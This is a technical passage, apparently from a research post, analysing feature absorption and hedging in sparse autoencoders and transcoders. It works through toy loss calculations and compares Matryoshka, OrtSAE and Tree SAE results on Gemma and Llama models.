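The two-feature example shows why this protects a parent (the calculation is new). Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent and the full dictionary contains both latents. On a child input, f₁ + f₂, the losses are:

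| | Parent latent fires | Parent latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, inner dictionary | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error, full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| L1, inner dictionary | 1 | 0 |
| L1, full dictionary | 2 | 1 |

Child inputs make up 5% of the data, so silencing the parent on them adds 0.05 to the expected error. If the sparsity penalty applies only to the full dictionary, silencing the parent lowers the penalty by 0.05λ, and keeping it active gives the lower loss whenever λ is below 1. If the penalty applies to both dictionaries, as in the formula above, the reduction is 0.10λ and the threshold falls to 0.5. Both thresholds are easy to meet, because a useful SAE needs λ to be much smaller than 1. At λ = 1, the L1 penalty would halve the activation of even an isolated feature.

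Partial absorption remains. If the child latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent's direction, the inner dictionary's error rises by δ², while the sparsity penalty falls in proportion to δ. The loss is lowest at δ = λ/2 with one penalty and δ = λ with two. At λ = 0.1, the parent latent still fires on child inputs, at 0.95 with one penalty and 0.90 with two. Unlike the earlier protections, this one works even when the child never occurs without its parent.

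Most trained Matryoshka SAEs use BatchTopK, where merging helps because it frees a slot. Suppose k = 2 and an input contains the parent, the child and one unrelated feature. The parent latent is in every nested dictionary, and the other two latents are only in the full one. Merging removes an error of 1 from the full dictionary but adds an error of 1 to each smaller dictionary, because the parent is now missing there. With one smaller dictionary, these effects cancel. With four, the loss is 3 lower for separation than for merging.

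The protection disappears if parent and child enter at the same level, because then no dictionary contains the parent without the child. For example, the feature for a very common word could easily end up in the smallest dictionary along with the feature for its first letter.

### What nesting does to absorption scores

Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, both on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. The researchers trained both SAEs on the same data in the same order, so the comparison is fairly well controlled.

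Nesting made reconstruction slightly worse (70% of variance explained, compared with 72%) and lengthened training by about half.

Their further tests, on 200 million tokens, fit the slot calculation. A version with three nested dictionaries, the smallest with 8,192 latents, had more absorption than the standard version, which has five, the smallest with 2,048. A version with ten, the smallest with 384, had slightly less absorption than the standard. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss increased absorption.

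The effect also appears outside spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the corresponding female-words latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general female-words latent still fired on the name. This example is hand-picked, but it shows the pattern in a hierarchy whose labels nobody chose in advance.

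Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores of the seven SAE types they compared, although the design often lost its overall advantage above an L0 of 200.

### The price of nesting: feature hedging

The inner dictionary in the example has one latent for two features. Of the inputs where this latent fires, four-fifths contain the parent alone and one-fifth contain both the parent and the child. If the latent fires at 1 on all of them, the decoder with the lowest error is their average, f₁ + 0.2f₂. This reduces the inner dictionary's expected error from 0.05 to 0.04. Letting the latent fire more strongly on inputs that contain the child reduces the error to 0.038 and raises the child's weight in the decoder from 0.2 to 0.24 of the parent's.

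Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. They trained a one-latent SAE on two features with these rates and found that the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder.

In a Matryoshka SAE, the full dictionary limits hedging because, when the parent occurs alone, the parent latent adds some of f₂ by mistake and no other latent removes it. The parent latent's decoder settles at about f₁ + 0.11f₂ with one inner dictionary of equal weight, and at about f₁ + 0.17f₂ with four that contain the parent but not the child. Adding small dictionaries therefore strengthens the protection against absorption but makes hedging worse.

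Hedging comes from the reconstruction error. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here because the child never appears without its parent, so a latent that reads both directions fires no more often than one that reads only the parent. Hedging also affects features that are merely correlated. It gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, whereas absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider.

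To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They checked how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Absorption changes a parent's encoder but not its decoder, so they attributed the movement to hedging. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute used for several kinds of link.

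A low absorption score can hide this problem. A parent latent that writes f₁ + 0.2f₂ still supplies the full amount of f₁, so SAEBench detects no absorption. But steering the model with this latent also adds some of the child feature, f₂.

Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can offset each other. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionary an adjustable weight. With one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 recovered all four features almost perfectly. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all of them, and the best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

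They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 40 on Gemma 2 2B, using ten seeds for each setting. Giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing, Targeted Probe Perturbation and splitting, compared with both equal weights and no nesting. Absorption stayed low. Bussmann and colleagues had preferred equal weights, but the alternative they considered reduced the smaller dictionaries' weights much more. It would give the smallest of their five dictionaries about 6% of the largest one's weight, compared with 32% under the 0.75 rule.

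Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels, as Martin-Linares and Ling point out.

### Penalising similar decoder directions

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) keeps a single dictionary and adds a penalty on similar decoder directions. At each training step, the method randomly divides the latents into chunks of about 8,000. For each latent, it finds the highest cosine similarity with any other latent in its chunk and squares it. The penalty is the average of these squared values.

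In the two-feature example, the decoder directions have a similarity of 0 when separate and 0.71 when merged, or 0.5 after squaring. The penalty therefore favours separation, and with a large enough weight it would outweigh the benefit of merging.

The penalty is smaller for weaker parents. If the parent is c times as strong as the child, the squared similarity is c²/(1 + c²). The "short" latent's similarity of 0.12 to the S probe would contribute only about 0.014, or nothing if the latent had a closer neighbour in the same chunk. However, the incentive to merge under BatchTopK also shrinks as the parent gets weaker, because merging saves an error of c² if the parent is the feature that would otherwise be dropped.

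On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption than in traditional SAEs. The rate was 0.17 lower than for BatchTopK and slightly higher than for Matryoshka. They give exact figures for layer 20 of two models, again at an L0 of 70, where a higher rate means more absorption:

| Dictionary | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Gemma: variance explained | Gemma: decoder similarity | Llama 3 8B: absorption | Llama: variance explained | Llama: decoder similarity |
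|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.490 | 0.704 | 0.517 |
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.769 | 0.327 |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.762 | 0.107 |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.022 | 0.722 | 0.149 |

OrtSAE is built on BatchTopK, so BatchTopK is the most informative baseline. Compared with it, OrtSAE reduces absorption by 57% on Gemma and 53% on Llama, while Matryoshka reduces it by 93% and 85%. OrtSAE loses much less reconstruction quality than Matryoshka, especially on Llama. The table gives only one score per dictionary and doesn't show variation across seeds, but the ranking is the same in both models and the gaps are large.

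Low nearest-neighbour similarity is poor evidence that a parent latent is intact. In the table, OrtSAE has the lowest similarity in both models but three to six times as much absorption as Matryoshka. This matters for the GPT-2 small experiments, which used nearest-neighbour similarity as a sign of splitting.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

*Tree SAE* goes further by assigning each child latent to a parent and letting the child fire only when its parent is active. It also trains with a nested reconstruction loss like Matryoshka's and periodically moves inactive children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

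This rule prevents full absorption within an assigned pair. If the parent latent is inactive on "short", its "short" child must be inactive too, and the dictionary loses both features. Partial absorption is still possible because the parent only has to be above zero, but the TopK limit doesn't encourage it, since the parent takes up a slot at any strength.

The tree's weakness is that each latent has only one immediate parent. "Short" starts with S and is also an adjective, and neither of those features implies the other. A tree can place the "short" latent under one of them, but then only the nested loss protects the other from absorption.

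In experiments on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs had less absorption than TopK SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs with matched sparsity at each level. Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs at about 6,000 latents and similarly at about 49,000. The paper shows these results only in plots. Its filter on letters and its small language model also make the comparison less convincing than the ones on Gemma.

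Tree SAEs reconstructed better than both alternatives, which suggests that protecting parent features doesn't always worsen reconstruction. Their main drawback was that they had more latents that never fire.

### What would a nested transcoder prefer?

All of these scores are for local SAEs. Paulo and colleagues expected Matryoshka training to help transcoders too, and the two-feature example supports that expectation, with one useful difference.

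Let u₁ again be the MLP's response to the parent and u₂ the further response when the child is present, both of length one. The inner dictionary contains only the parent latent, which writes u₁. On a child input it has to approximate u₁ + u₂, and the best strength depends on the angle between the two responses:

| Angle between u₁ and u₂ | Best strength of the parent latent | Inner error if silent | Inner error at best strength |
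|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 180° | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 90° the result is the same as for a local SAE. At 180°, where the child cancels the parent's response, it is best for the parent latent not to fire. In the example of an MLP that promotes "-s" after plural nouns except irregular ones, a nested transcoder could leave the plural latent off for "mice", which matches what the layer does. A nested local SAE would push the same latent to fire, because "mice" is still plural in the activations it reconstructs.

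The nesting rewards keeping a parent, and the transcoder's target determines where the parent should be active. A flat transcoder has the right target, but its sparsity penalty still rewards merging. Hedging also occurs in the nested transcoder, because the inner loss pulls the parent's decoder towards u₁ + 0.2u₂.

A skip path might weaken the protection. If all the nested reconstructions include the skip path and it already supplies u₁, the inner dictionary's reconstruction gets no worse when the parent latent is inactive.

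### Nesting an end-to-end loss

The same change would remove the main weakness of end-to-end training, which does not protect against absorption when the child always implies its parent. Suppose each nested reconstruction has to reproduce the language model's output. If the parent latent is inactive on a child input, the model's output computed from the inner dictionary's reconstruction lacks the parent's effect. For small errors, this adds about h/2 to the KL divergence, where h is the output's sensitivity to the parent's direction. Leaving the parent inactive still lowers the full dictionary's sparsity penalty by φ, so the parent stays active if φ is below h/2.

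The amount of protection now depends on h, so parents that matter more to the output get more of it. The approximation is crude because removing a whole feature is not a small error and the effects of parent and child may interact.

The dictionary might still represent first letters poorly under this objective. They rarely affect the prediction of ordinary text, so h would be small and the dictionary could drop them. The objective also takes much more compute than a local Matryoshka SAE, which needs little for its extra reconstructions, because a nested end-to-end loss has to run the later layers once for each dictionary. Karvonen's approach of adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens would keep the extra compute manageable.

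Martin-Linares and Ling already combine nesting with attribution in their distilled Matryoshka SAEs, but they use attribution only to select latents between training rounds, so they don't test a nested downstream loss.

### Separating the objective from the structure

Nested transcoders already exist at a large scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They were trained using a version of the Matryoshka loss. Comparing these transcoders with those in the first Gemma Scope wouldn't isolate the effect of nesting, because the language models and sparsity penalties also differ.

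A cleaner test would train four kinds of SAE on the same layer of the residual stream, so that one probe serves for all of them. The calculations predict the following for a strict parent–child pair in which both features affect the output:

| Training loss | Single dictionary | Nested dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Local reconstruction | Merging favoured | Parent protected according to its size in the activations |
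| KL divergence | Merging favoured | Parent protected according to its effect on the output |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of the structure, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the objective. If the objective matters only with nesting, the rows should differ in the right-hand column but hardly at all in the left.

The SAEs would need equal width, equal L0 and the same training data in the same order. Each kind would need several seeds, because the scores may be noisy and KL-only dictionaries vary between runs. Besides absorption, the test should record the main latent's precision and how much of the child's direction it writes, because absorption scores alone would not reveal hedging. It should also include parent features known to affect the output on ordinary text, so that an objective isn't marked down for ignoring letters the model barely uses there.

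A smaller experiment would be enough for transcoders. Training the same transcoder with and without nesting would isolate the effect of nesting, and a probe on the MLP's input could be used to count the inputs on which each parent latent fails to activate when it should. Cases like "mice", where the parent latent should stay inactive, would need to be handled separately.
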